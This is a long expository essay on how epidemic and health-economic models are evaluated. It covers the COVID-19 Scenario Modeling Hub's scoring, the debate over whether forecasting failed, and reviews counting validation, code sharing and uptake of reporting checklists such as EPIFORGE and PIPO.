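A forecast has to account for everything that affects the outcome, including future government policy. The Hub therefore asked for "unconditional" forecasts, though most teams still made assumptions about policy and behaviour. A scenario projection depends on its stated conditions, so if it assumes that 70% of people get a vaccine and 85% do, it will probably not match events even if the model is perfect. A projection can also match events because errors in its assumptions and its model cancel out.

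The US Scenario Modeling Hub was the largest test of this problem. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each covering 12 to 52 weeks ahead and drawing on four to nine teams. A typical round had four scenarios, combining two levels of one uncertain condition with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the scenario assumptions and the models separately.

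Howerton and colleagues first checked whether reality fell between the two levels that the organisers had chosen for each assumption, which they call bracketing. For example, if the scenarios assumed that either 70% or 80% of people would be vaccinated and the real figure was 76%, they bracketed it. Howerton and colleagues had data to check 19 pairs of assumptions, and 14 of the pairs bracketed reality. They could not check assumptions about restrictions such as distancing, because they found no sufficiently detailed data. In seven of the 14 rounds of projections, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection, which made the remaining weeks of those rounds useless for testing the models.

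Howerton and colleagues then discarded the weeks after such a variant took over. From the remaining weeks they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. They scored those projections as if they were forecasts.

The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of the weekly counts of cases, 80% of hospital admissions and 78% of deaths. The typical individual model's intervals contained only 40% to 42%. Howerton and colleagues describe the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels", which is generous, because outcomes fell outside the intervals about four times as often as they should have. The method of combining the models helped, because the Scenario Hub averaged their probabilities, which preserves disagreement between them. If one model confidently projects 100 deaths and another projects 500, this method puts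 half the chance near 100 and half near 500. Averaging their ranges would give a narrow range around 300, which neither model supports.

Howerton and colleagues also compared the ensemble with a model that assumed no change from current levels. The ensemble's error was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths. Compared with the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, its error was 48% higher for cases, 41% higher for admissions and about twice as high for deaths. Newer data gave the forecasters an advantage for most weeks, but the ensemble benefited because the evaluators chose the best-matching scenarios after the event.

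The projections were weaker at predicting changes of direction. Howerton and colleagues classified each week in each place as rising, flat or falling. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it identified only 24% of the rises.

Separating the two sources of error helps explain individual failures. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios bracketed the Delta variant's transmissibility, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected and that people became less cautious when cases were low, which the scenarios had not captured. For the first Omicron wave, all the assumptions bracketed what happened, and the projections followed the epidemic closely over three months.

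The separation is incomplete, however. If the models were sound and the evaluators had picked the most realistic scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, less realistic scenarios did as well or better, so some of the good scores were probably luck. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred, which would give a cleaner test.

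### Did forecasting fail?

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, June 2020; later version in the International Journal of Forecasting, 2022) argued that epidemic forecasting had a poor record and that governments had trusted it too much. It cites a warning that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April 18,569 patients were in hospital and the number in intensive care had begun to fall. A Massachusetts General Hospital model projected over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The paper also compares eight Forecast Hub forecasts of US deaths in a single week, made about three weeks ahead, whose central estimates ranged from 2,419 to 11,190.

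Ioannidis and colleagues blamed forecasting failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, undisclosed methods, groupthink and a tendency to publicise the most extreme forecasts. They also argued that exaggerated forecasts did harm by keeping heart patients away from hospitals and leaving wards empty while other treatment was delayed.

The essay also has weaknesses. Its examples were chosen after the event, and several come from news reports that gave the top of a range. It says that a forecast of up to 150,000 human deaths from foot-and-mouth disease led to the slaughter of millions of animals, but the paper it cites appeared in 2002, after the 2001 cull, and estimated deaths from a different disease, BSE ("mad cow disease"), if it had infected sheep. The essay was also written early in the pandemic. It put total deaths at about 410,000, although it allowed that later waves might kill millions.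 Colonna and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Others replied that critics had misunderstood what the models were for. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* answers a similar attack by Vikram Patel of Harvard by pointing out that the largest death tolls were worst cases that assumed nobody would intervene. The paper adds that predictions, behaviour and epidemics "co-evolve", so a frightening forecast may prove wrong because it leads people to stay at home. Cramer and colleagues also mention this feedback as a difficulty for forecasters. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, report a similar problem when governments keep changing the rules. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that a wrong doomsday prediction might do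 some good by encouraging better hygiene, but they objected to leaders who treated such predictions as certain.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, rejected both sides. He argued that past epidemics have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous events account for most of the deaths, so a single best estimate gives little information about the danger. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thinks policymakers need such forecasts but found them unreliable, while Taleb thinks using a single number for these decisions is itself the mistake. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that Taleb's evidence came from the 72 most noticed epidemics in history and left out the countless small outbreaks that nobody recorded.

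Modellers can plausibly attribute some forecast failures to people reacting to the forecast, but not others. People who die of COVID-19 on a given day were mostly infected weeks earlier, so changes in behaviour after the forecast cannot explain why deaths fell outside IHME's next-day prediction intervals in most states. People and governments do have time to react to a projection for several months ahead, but modellers still need evidence that the projection changed what people did. In Liberia in 2014, for example, weekly Ebola cases had peaked before CDC published its projection of 1.4 million cases.

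The word "failed" is also too broad. The title of a 2020 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, fits the later evidence better. The ensemble's forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead were clearly better than the baseline, but forecasts of cases during surges mostly failed, and forecasts several months ahead were poor.

### Good scores and the choice between policies

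A good forecast score shows that a model tracks the epidemic under the policies in force and that its stated uncertainty is about right. In a policy comparison, this supports the model's estimate of what happens if policy stays the same, but it does not test the estimate of what a different policy would do.

With schools open, the ten-day and five-day versions of the imaginary city's model both forecast that weekly cases will rise from 1,000 to about 3,900 in four weeks, so they get the same score. With schools closed, the ten-day version projects about 1,400 weekly cases after four weeks, and the five-day version about 700. Even years of excellent scores with schools open would not show which version better projects cases with schools closed.

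Some accurate forecasting models cannot compare policies. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated made explicit assumptions that distancing or other behaviour would change, and several of the best relied mostly on statistical patterns in past data. A model that extends recent trends may forecast deaths very well without representing schools, so it cannot estimate the effect of closing them. A model may also forecast badly and still rank two policies correctly, as in the vaccine example, where both true death rates were double the assumed ones.

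Forecast scores are more informative about a policy's effect when the policy changes during the test. If many cities close their schools at different times, a team can forecast the effect of each closure before it begins. Repeatedly accurate forecasts would then be evidence for the team's estimate of the effect. Ordinary hub evaluations average over all weeks and do not isolate such cases.

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation did not try to assess the contrast between scenarios with and without a measure, which they say is what matters when officials are deciding whether to adopt it. Two of the Scenario Hub's rounds informed the decision to recommend an updated COVID-19 booster for a wide range of ages from September 2022. The hub's projections for those rounds scored well against the deaths and hospital admissions that followed, but the projected effect of the recommendation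 could not be checked in the same way, because nobody could observe that autumn without it.

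## How much evaluation published studies report, 2020 to 2026

Teams that sent forecasts to the COVID-19 hubs knew the organisers would score them, but most teams that published simulation models during the pandemic faced no such test. Health officials reading their papers could judge a model only by the checks the paper described. Several groups have since reviewed hundreds of these papers and counted the checks.

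### How the reviewers read 536 papers

*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (January 2026) is the fullest count for COVID-19 models, though it covers only agent-based models. On 30 January 2024 the reviewers searched four databases for English-language journal articles and conference papers from 2020 to 2023 that combined COVID-19 terms with terms such as "agent-based model". They found 902 records, read the titles and abstracts of 860 and the full text of 578, and kept 536.

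Almost all the records, 893, came from Web of Science. PubMed returned only three. That search must have missed many papers, because PubMed indexes *Scientific Reports*, which published 36 of the 536 studies. In effect, the sample is the agent-based COVID-19 papers that Web of Science lists.

To decide what to look for, the reviewers collected early commentaries on COVID-19 modelling and turned every theme that came up in at least two of them into a criterion. This gave nine criteria in three groups:

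- For transparency and re-use, they asked whether the team used open-source software for agent-based modelling, followed a standard reporting protocol such as ODD, stated its assumptions and limitations, put its code in a permanent repository, and built on an existing model.
- For collaboration, they asked whether the authors came from more than one discipline and whether stakeholders, such as health officials or head teachers, took part in the modelling.
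- For evaluation, they asked whether the team reported any verification, calibration, sensitivity analysis or validation, and whether it quantified uncertainty.

Two people read each paper independently and filled in the same form. They gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, ranging from 69% to 84% across pairs. A senior researcher went back to the paper to settle each disagreement, which happened for about a quarter of the entries. Differences of a few percentage points between groups of papers therefore mean little.

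### What the studies reported

| What the study reports | Studies | Share of 536 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model can help policymakers | 354 | 66% |
| At least one kind of evaluation | 408 | 76% |
| Calibration | 263 | 49% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 209 | 39% |
| Validation | 189 | 35% |
| Verification | 70 | 13% |
| A framework covering all four kinds | 12 | 2.2% |

A study could count toward the 76% with little evaluation. If the imaginary city's team had written only that it adjusted transmission until simulated cases rose by 5% a day, the reviewers would have counted its paper as evaluated, even though the versions of the model with five-day and ten-day infectious periods would both have matched that growth rate. On average, the 408 studies counted as evaluated each reported fewer than two of the four kinds of evaluation. At most 259 of the 536 studies reported verification or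 validation, so more than half reported neither a check of the code nor a test against the real system.

The last row may leave out teams that carried out all four kinds of evaluation without describing them as one framework. But only 70 studies reported verification, so at most 13% reported all four.

Some of the categories are also loose. The reviewers say that common approaches to evaluation included comparing results with observed data or with another model, so the 189 validated studies probably include some that only compared two models. The reviewers also counted runs that systematically adjusted key parameters as verification, though others would call this sensitivity analysis.

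Uncertainty quantification was more common, reported in 407 studies (76%). The reviewers counted a study if it reported uncertainty from either chance or the model's inputs. Teams typically repeated their runs and gave confidence intervals, which show the effect of chance, or varied the inputs. In CovidSim, chance changed the death totals far less than uncertain inputs did, but a team that reported only the effect of chance would still have met the criterion.

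Of the 536 studies, 92% stated their assumptions, 65% stated their limitations, and 41% had code that readers could download. Only 36 studies (7%) followed a standard protocol for describing models, and 31 of those used ODD.

### Studies that claim to be useful for policy

The reviewers classed a study as policy-claiming if it said explicitly that policymakers or other decision-makers could use the model or its results, with words such as "inform", "support", "assist" or "guide". This definition covers both a model that a city commissioned and a paper on contact networks that mentions policy use only in one sentence at the end.

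| What the study reports | Policy-claiming studies (354) | Other studies (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | 283 (80%) | 125 (69%) |
| Validation | 145 (41%) | 44 (24%) |
| Involvement of stakeholders | 61 (17%) | 12 (7%) |
| Both assumptions and limitations | 231 (65%) | 103 (57%) |
| A standard protocol | 29 (8%) | 7 (4%) |
| Code that readers can download | 137 (39%) | 82 (45%) |
| Building on an existing model | 119 (34%) | 76 (42%) |

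Teams that claimed their work was useful for policy reported more evaluation than the others. The 17-percentage-point difference in validation is much too large to put down to chance. These teams shared code slightly less often, but a gap of that size would turn up about one time in six even if both groups shared code equally often.

Of the 354 studies that make policy claims, 209 (59%) report no validation and 71 (20%) report no evaluation of any kind. They report validation more often than the other studies, but this is a modest achievement because some of the others had less need of it. The 536 studies include 81 that developed methods, such as ways to run large simulations faster. Unlike a team that tells a health department which policy to choose, a team that offers only a faster algorithm has no particular reason to compare its output with hospital records.

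Few of the claims came with evidence that anyone in government had been involved. Stakeholders took part in 73 of the 536 studies. In 23 of these they informed the assumptions, in 21 they helped choose the scenarios, and in 12 they gave an expert opinion on whether the model was sound. Research teams reported in only 16 studies (3%) that stakeholders had used the results to make decisions.

### From 2020 to 2023

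Reporting improved during the pandemic. The share of studies that reported at least one kind of evaluation rose from about 59% of those published in 2020 to 81% in 2023, and the share that reported validation rose from 22% to 43%. The share that reported stakeholder involvement rose from 5% to almost 17%, and the share that stated limitations rose from 53% to 73%. The 2020 figures come from only 58 studies, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in validation.

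By 2023, a larger share of studies reported validating their models, but the studies were not much easier for outsiders to check. The share with downloadable code stayed between 36% and 46% with no steady gain, and fewer than 9% in any year followed a standard protocol for describing the model.

The improvement also came after governments had made many of their decisions. The first of the 536 papers appeared on 20 May 2020, about two months after Britain locked down, and publication peaked between July and September 2021. Only 13 of the papers published in 2020 reported any validation. The reviewers grouped papers by publication date, so some 2021 papers describe work that governments might have seen earlier.

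### What other reviews of epidemic models found

The figures might look different for epidemic models that are not agent-based. *Do COVID-19 Infectious Disease Models Incorporate the Social Determinants of Health?* (2024) examined 83 studies from the first months of the pandemic that included at least one social factor, usually age. More than half of the models were compartmental. *An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) examined 136 papers that predicted the epidemic in all or part of the United States. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022) checked whether 1,338 papers on infectious diseases from 2019 and 2021 shared their code and data.

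| Review | Studies covered | Report validation | Report sensitivity analysis | Share code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* | 536 agent-based COVID-19 studies, 2020–2023 | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| *Do COVID-19 Infectious Disease Models Incorporate the Social Determinants of Health?* | 83 COVID-19 studies, to August 2020 | 37% (external) | 55% | 28% |
| Nixon and colleagues | 136 US COVID-19 studies, to August 2021 | 75% of short-term predictions | 13% | Not counted |
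| Zavalis and Ioannidis | 1,338 infectious-disease studies, 2019 and 2021 | Not counted | Not counted | 26% |

The first two reviews agree closely on validation but define other checks differently. The review of the 83 early models used "internal validation" to mean checking both that the equations work as intended and that the model fits the data used to build it. Only 12% of those studies reported it, whereas 49% of the agent-based studies reported calibration alone. The reviews differ in both the kinds of model they cover and their definitions, and the totals don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

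The 75% that Nixon's team found is much higher because it covers only short-term predictions. The team wanted to separate forecasts from projections, but the papers used those terms so loosely that the team sorted predictions by time horizon instead. It counted 63 papers with predictions up to four weeks ahead and 82 with longer ones, and a few papers had both. It checked only the short-term group for comparisons with later data, because long-term projections rest on assumptions that may not come true. The figure therefore excludes the longer projections that health departments usually need when they compare policies.

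Nixon and colleagues also assessed the quality of the comparisons, which few other reviewers did. They counted a comparison only if the paper fitted its model to data up to some date and then compared its predictions with later data. Of the 63 short-term papers, 47 did this. But 39 of the 63 showed predictions from a single date, and only 14 showed predictions spread over more than two months. A model that predicts well from one week in a steady decline may fail when cases start to rise, as many of the Forecast Hub's models did. Of the 47 papers with a comparison, seven used a simple baseline and six checked the accuracy of their intervals.

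Half of the 136 papers gave no quantitative uncertainty for their predictions, and 36% stated no limitations in the sections where readers would look for them. The sample was favourable, because Nixon's team took 119 of the papers from journals in the top tenth of their fields by citations, and the other 17 were preprints by teams in the Forecast Hub.

The Hub's rules may have improved its teams' papers. Only one of the 14 short-term papers by Hub teams showed predictions from a single date, compared with 38 of the other 49. The comparison is small, and teams that join a hub may have been more careful to begin with. One of Nixon's co-authors, Nicholas Reich, is a director of the Hub, and other co-authors had submitted models to it, but the counts are simple enough for outsiders to repeat.

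### Counting shared code and data

Zavalis and Ioannidis had too many papers to read each one closely for code and data. They used a program that searches the text for phrases such as "code" near "available", or for the name of the code-sharing site GitHub. It found shared code in 21.5% of the papers. They then checked samples by hand. Of 29 papers that the program had flagged, 24 really shared their code, and so did 11 of 106 that it had passed over. They combined the two results to correct the estimate:

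```
share of papers with code = 21.5% × (24/29) + 78.5% × (11/106) ≈ 26%
```

The correction was larger for data. The program found shared data in 24.8% of papers, but it missed many that mentioned a download link in a figure or in unusual wording. The corrected share was 41.1%.

Code sharing hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. By the program's count, teams with agent-based models shared code most often, at 34%, compared with 20% for compartmental models. The 41% rate among the COVID-19 agent-based studies is therefore probably higher than the rate for epidemic models in general.

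Hardly any teams registered a protocol, a public record of their planned methods. The program flagged six of the 1,338 papers as having one, and Zavalis and Ioannidis confirmed five. They accept that registration may not suit exploratory models. But without it, readers usually cannot tell whether a team chose its test before or after seeing how the model performed.

### Influential models were not much better

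Weak reporting also affects influential models. In *Transparency Assessment of COVID-19 Models*, Jalali, DiGennaro and Sridhar (2020) scored 29 models on 27 criteria for transparency. The models had all attracted a lot of attention from scientists or informed government responses. Most did well on reporting uncertainty analysis, but about half had no shared code and a quarter had no published equations. An outside reader of such a model could not have found an error like the imaginary city's double-counted school contacts.

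Incomplete reporting predates the pandemic. Jalali, DiGennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and Reproducibility of Simulation Modeling in Epidemiology and Health Policy*, collected 1,613 simulation studies published between 1967 and 2016. Almost half neither gave the model's equations nor referred to a paper that did. That share fell from 61% in 1997–2001 to 40% in 2012–2016.

Jalali's team then assessed 100 of the studies against 26 criteria, choosing 50 that were highly cited for their age and 50 at random from the rest. More than 80% of the studies met each of seven criteria, mostly simple ones such as stating the model's objective. Only about 2% shared code. Highly cited studies met 48% of the criteria on testing and the randomly chosen ones met 42%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Neither the journal's standing nor the paper's length predicted the overall score.

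Asking the modellers afterwards may not help either. Jalali and colleagues cite an attempt to collect simulation model code in a public registry. Only 7.3% of the researchers replied, and 1.6% agreed to post their code.

### Models of health services and cancer

Health economists have had guidance on validation for longer than most epidemic modellers, but reviews from 2026 find similar gaps in health economics. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* (Chen, Banstola and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 studies of programmes that train local people to give basic care. The models estimate what a programme costs and how much it improves health, often over many years. The studies met an average of 67% of the applicable items on a standard checklist, and validation was rare.

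Of the 37 studies, 31 (84%) concluded that the programmes were cost-effective. They may well be right, since many of the models took the programmes' effects from randomised trials. But a trial does not test the rest of the model, such as how long it assumes the benefits last after the trial ends. Eleven of the studies in poorer countries also relied on expert opinion or assumptions for some of their costs.

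The *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* assessed 17 modelling studies that estimated measures of surgical care. Only six described every step in building the model, and only two carried out any form of validation. Validation was one of the quality criteria that at least 60% of the experts the reviewers consulted had rated as important.

For cancer, validateHE's *validate your health-economic model*, the website of a tool that uses AI agents to check such models, cites a 2026 systematic review in which 30% of decision models reported any validation. It also cites a study of early breast cancer in which under 4% of model evaluations reported validating the computerised model, roughly what others call verification. The tool's makers have an interest in showing that validation is rare. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, a news brief, puts external validation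 at 18% in models of health-system investment, citing a rapid review in *BMJ Global Health*. These figures are rough guides at best, because reviewers define validation differently.

### Checks that nobody wrote down

All these reviewers counted what papers reported, which may differ from what the teams did. The reviewers of the 83 early COVID-19 models assumed that a team had not done a check if its paper did not mention it. That assumption is least safe for verification, because programmers test their code as they write it and few think a paper needs to say so. The figure of 13% for the agent-based studies probably understates how many teams checked their programs, but readers of the other studies have no evidence of how well those teams checked theirs.

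A missing report of validation is better evidence that the work wasn't done than a missing report of verification. A team whose model agreed with new data would have good reason to publish the comparison, so a team that left it out more likely never made it, or made it and got a poor result.

When a team uses someone else's model, a reviewer who goes paper by paper can miss tests that others have already run. Thirty of the 536 agent-based studies, for example, used Covasim, an openly shared program that another team may already have tested. But any earlier tests may not cover the new use.

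### Checks that were reported but weak

Most of the counts also record only whether a check is present, so the totals give equal credit to good and bad checks. For example, a reviewer who accepted the Edinburgh team's claim to have validated CovidSim would have recorded a validation, although the team had mostly calibrated the model. Jalali and colleagues gave one point for each criterion a study met, regardless of the criterion's importance, and acknowledge that this offers little insight into quality.

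In Nixon's review, three-quarters of the short-term papers compared predictions with later data, but only 14 of the 63 (22%) showed predictions over more than two months. Probably fewer still used data that covered a change of policy, which matters most for choosing between policies. None of these reviews reports how many did.

Outsiders who examine models closely often find mistakes. validateHE cites a study of 41 appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. In 39 of them, the company's model had at least one reported error. Many of these errors may have been too small to affect the decision. Even so, NICE could not have learned much from a company's statement that it had verified its model.

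### What governments saw

Most of the reviewers looked only at journal and conference papers, but governments often received results in other forms, such as Imperial's Report 9 or work done for SPI-M-O. The reviewers of the 536 studies say they may have missed models in preprints and reports, and Jalali and colleagues say they may have missed privately developed models. Nixon and colleagues could judge how papers reported the work but not how anyone used it, because modellers seldom write about how their work is used.

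Nobody knows whether the unpublished work was better or worse. A team with two days to answer a minister may have skipped checks that it later added for a journal. But a committee with several models of the same epidemic can compare them and question the modellers directly, and a paper need not mention the comparison or the questioning. A department that follows the AQuA Book should hold assurance statements. Reviewers would have to read those statements alongside the published papers to find out how well governments' own models were tested.

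## 2021 to 2026: checklists for epidemic models and their uptake

The reviewers who counted missing checks in COVID-19 papers each drew up their own criteria, because epidemic modellers had no agreed list of what a paper should report. From 2021 modellers published several such lists. Reviews based on them show that many papers leave out details a reader needs, but there is little evidence so far that the lists have changed what modellers write.

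### EPIFORGE 2020: reporting a forecast

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 19-item checklist called EPIFORGE 2020. The team used a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts scores proposals over several rounds. The 46 panellists, who included modellers and people who use models, rated the importance of each proposed item from 1 to 10. They kept items that averaged 8 or more, dropped those below 5, and discussed the rest at a meeting in January 2020. The checklist appeared in a journal in October 2021, 18 months after the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts.

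Several items deal with faults that had misled readers before. Authors must state whether they made the forecast in real time or after the event, because a modeller who knows the outcome can tune the model to it. They must justify how far ahead the forecast runs, so CDC's Ebola team would have had to justify forecasting 145 days ahead. Where possible, they should compare the forecast with a simple benchmark, which few of the papers in Nixon's review did. Pollett and colleagues also encourage authors to publish the forecast with a date-stamped version number, so that outsiders can confirm it came before the event.

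Authors can satisfy some items by explaining an omission. For example, they must share their code or say why they cannot, and Pollett and colleagues accept intellectual property and the risk of misuse as possible reasons. The checklist covers only reporting, so a poor forecast can meet all 19 items. Pollett and colleagues suggest that many items would also suit scenario projections, but none covers evidence for the difference between two scenarios.

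### A checklist for rerunning the model

The Infectious Disease Modeling Reproducibility Checklist has the narrower aim of making sure that another team could repeat the work. Its 22 questions cover details as small as the operating system version. Such details can matter. Edeling's team could reproduce Report 9's numbers on one computer system but not on another.

A checklist is of little use if two readers of the same paper fill it in differently. For *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist* (2023), four researchers at the coordination centre of MIDAS, a US network of infectious-disease modellers, independently applied it to 46 COVID-19 papers from March to July 2020. All but seven of the papers were preprints. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

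```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

If two raters each answer "yes" for 90% of papers, chosen at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero, and 91% agreement gives only 0.5. The team used a version of kappa for more than two raters and counted values above 0.4 as at least moderate agreement.

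| Category | Sample question | Papers that report it | Average kappa for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational environment | Which version of the operating system did the team use? | 2% | 0.90 |
| Analytical software | What is the software called? | 62% | 0.74 |
| Model description | Does the paper itself describe the model? | 92% | 0.71 |
| Model implementation | Is the code available? | 25% | 0.68 |
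| Experimental protocol | Does the paper give the parameters? | 39% | 0.63 |
| Data | Are the input data available? | 70% | 0.37 |

The raters agreed least on the question about data, perhaps because they were unsure what counts as input data. Some modellers put case counts into a model, while others take every number from earlier papers, and a rater might or might not treat numbers from papers as data. The team has since rewritten the question so that parameters count as data.

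The raters all worked at the same centre and two had helped develop the checklist, so outside raters might agree less often. The test also does not show that the results of a high-scoring paper can be reproduced, because the raters read the papers but did not rerun the models.

### PIPO: reporting how a model was fitted

In November 2025 Dankwa and colleagues published the Purpose-Inputs-Process-Outputs (PIPO) framework, a list of 16 items about calibration. Under "Purpose", modellers state the question the fitted model is meant to answer. The table gives sample items from the other headings, with entries the imaginary city's team might write. Its last column shows how often each item was missing, unclear or inaccessible in the 419 published models Dankwa's team reviewed.

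| Heading | Item | Entry for the city | Published models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of targets | One: reported cases rise 5% a day | 2% |
| Inputs | Why the team fitted these parameters | It fitted the transmission rate because contacts differ from place to place, and fixed the infectious period at ten days | 45% |
| Process | Measure of fit | The gap between simulated and reported daily growth | 45% |
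| Process | Code | A link to an open repository | 80% |
| Outputs | Uncertainty of the fitted values | Not estimated; the team reports a single value, 0.15 | 32% |

A reader of the city's paper could see from these entries that the team assumed a value for the infectious period, and could ask how a shorter one would change the results.

The 419 models came from 411 papers on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria published between January 2018 and January 2024. Two people scored each paper on the first 15 items. Modellers reported all 15 for 18 models (4%), between 11 and 14 for 277 (66%), and ten or fewer for 124 (30%).

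The measure of fit was missing or unclear for 45% of the models, so readers can't tell whether the team calculated how well the model fit the data or judged it by eye. For 43% of the models, the paper did not state whether the model included chance. The code was openly available for 82 models (20%), and for nine more the paper gave a link that did not lead to usable code.

Modellers used 298 of these models (71%) to evaluate or compare interventions. For 174 models, they reported only a single best set of parameter values, so readers cannot see whether another set fits equally well but favours a different policy.

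Dankwa and colleagues found no difference in reporting between years. Code sharing also changed little among the agent-based COVID-19 studies. PIPO has a place to report validation, but the review does not count how many models had any validation.

The scores are a rough measure because every item counts the same. A paper loses one point for leaving out the measure of fit and one for leaving out the number of targets, though the number of targets is usually much easier to work out from the rest of the paper. A paper can also get full marks for completely describing a bad calibration.

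### Individual-based models of the same diseases

Five years earlier, Hazelbag and colleagues reviewed 84 papers from 2013 to 2018 that used individual-based models of HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. The modellers combined a numerical measure of fit with a systematic search for parameter values in only 40 papers (48%). In 12 others they used an informal method that nobody could repeat exactly, and in the remaining 32 the reviewers could not tell how the modellers had searched. Only 14 of the 84 papers gave a reason for the choice of method.

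Some modellers said they had adjusted parameter values by hand because an algorithm had failed to converge. Hazelbag and colleagues point out that this failure may mean the data cannot identify the parameters, a problem that fitting by hand conceals. Fitting by hand can teach researchers a lot about how their model behaves, but Hazelbag and colleagues advise against it for work meant to inform public health.

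Thirty-one of the papers (37%) mentioned validating the model, close to the 35% in the review of agent-based COVID-19 studies. Hazelbag and colleagues proposed a calibration checklist that extends one written for cancer models in 2009.

### What 53 guidelines leave out

Modellers have many guidelines to choose from, though most come from health economics. Chaturvedi and colleagues began their review because they had trouble finding a tool for judging modelling studies for policy advice during the pandemic. Of the 53 documents they collected, 37 advise on reporting, 24 help readers assess a finished study, and eight do both.

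| What the guideline covers | Reporting guidelines (37) | Assessment tools (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values and their sources | 35 | 23 |
| Uncertainty about parameters | 34 | 22 |
| Whether the model's logic and code are correct | 20 | 15 |
| Comparison with independent data | 19 | 15 |
| Whether the authors interpret their results fairly | 10 | 9 |

Only 27% of the reporting guidelines deal with interpretation, which is a serious gap for policy models. The city's team could list every parameter and its source, run a full sensitivity analysis, and still write in its summary that closing the schools will end the epidemic, when that is true only if the infectious period is short. Nothing in the other 27 guidelines would prompt the team to check that claim against its results.

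EPIFORGE has an item on public health implications, but authors only have to comment on them. A sentence saying that the forecast can guide decision-makers, like the ones in most of the agent-based COVID-19 studies, would satisfy the item.

Chaturvedi's team used judgement to sort the recommendations into categories, and a different team might sort them differently. Coverage also does not show which recommendations matter most. The team plans to use the results to write a reporting guideline and an assessment tool for infectious-disease models in general, though it accepts that the field may be too varied for a single guideline or tool.

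### Have the checklists changed anything?

Hardly any authors report using a guideline. In a random sample, Chaturvedi's team found that one study in 100 did, and the true share could be as high as about 5%. Some authors may follow a guideline without mentioning it. Others may never come across one, since the team's own database searches missed eight of the 53 documents.

Earlier lists had little visible effect either. *Individual-Based Simulation Models of HIV Transmission* (Abuelezam, Rough and Seage, 2013) recommended how to report such models. According to Hazelbag and colleagues, 22 of the 32 papers it reviewed (69%) described how the modellers had calibrated the model. In Hazelbag and colleagues' own sample of mostly later papers, 52 of 84 (62%) described a search method, even counting informal ones. These figures give no sign of improvement, though they don't prove that reporting got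 worse, because the samples cover different diseases and the reviewers used different definitions.

Reviewers have used the checklists to assess papers. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria and scored each paper out of 18. The scores help readers compare papers, but they come too late to improve the papers under review.

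Ordinary peer review does not seem to fill the gaps in reporting. The MIDAS researchers rechecked the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of their 46 papers, all of which had started as preprints. Four had since appeared in peer-reviewed journals. One of these had added a precise identifier for its software, and the other three reported no more of the checklist than before. This is a very small sample, though it includes papers from both ends of the ranking.

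Journals could require a checklist for publication, as many already do for clinical trials and systematic reviews. Pollett and colleagues write that this requirement has led to "demonstrable improvements" in reporting, citing in part a study that compared reports of randomised trials from 2000 and 2006. Other things may have changed over those six years, so the comparison cannot show how much of any improvement came from compulsory checklists.

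For epidemic models, the evidence on journals is indirect. Dankwa's team found that the share of models with available code differed between journals by far more than chance would explain. It also differed between publishers, but when the team considered both together, only the difference between journals remained. Overall reporting scores also varied between journals, but a journal's impact factor accounted for only about 2% of the variation in models' scores (a correlation of 0.15).

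Dankwa and colleagues suggest that a publisher's rules on code may work only to the extent that each journal enforces them. That is plausible, but they did not measure enforcement. Some journals may instead attract authors who would have shared their code anyway, or models that are easier to share.

A better test would use papers written after the checklists came out. The 46 COVID-19 papers date from 2020 and the 419 models from 2018 to early 2024, so their modellers could not have followed the lists later applied to them, and the results are baselines. If some journals began to require PIPO and others did not, reviewers could repeat the count in both groups a few years later. An improvement in the first group alone would be good evidence that the requirement had changed reporting, though not that the models had become more accurate.

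### Approving a model before anyone uses it

Teams apply a reporting checklist when they write their paper, which may be long after a government has used the results. *[In]Credible Models*, by researchers at Malmö University in Sweden, contains two proposals for agent-based models that would take effect earlier.

Modellers start a verification and validation plan at the beginning of a project. They list the tests they intend to run, then add the results and any changes to the model as they go. The plan covers checks of the model's assumptions before programming starts, tests of the code, and comparisons of the output with data. It also records which experts approved which parts. Modellers can leave a component out of the plan only if they can argue that it is irrelevant to their model. A TRACE notebook serves a similar purpose but covers the whole modelling process.

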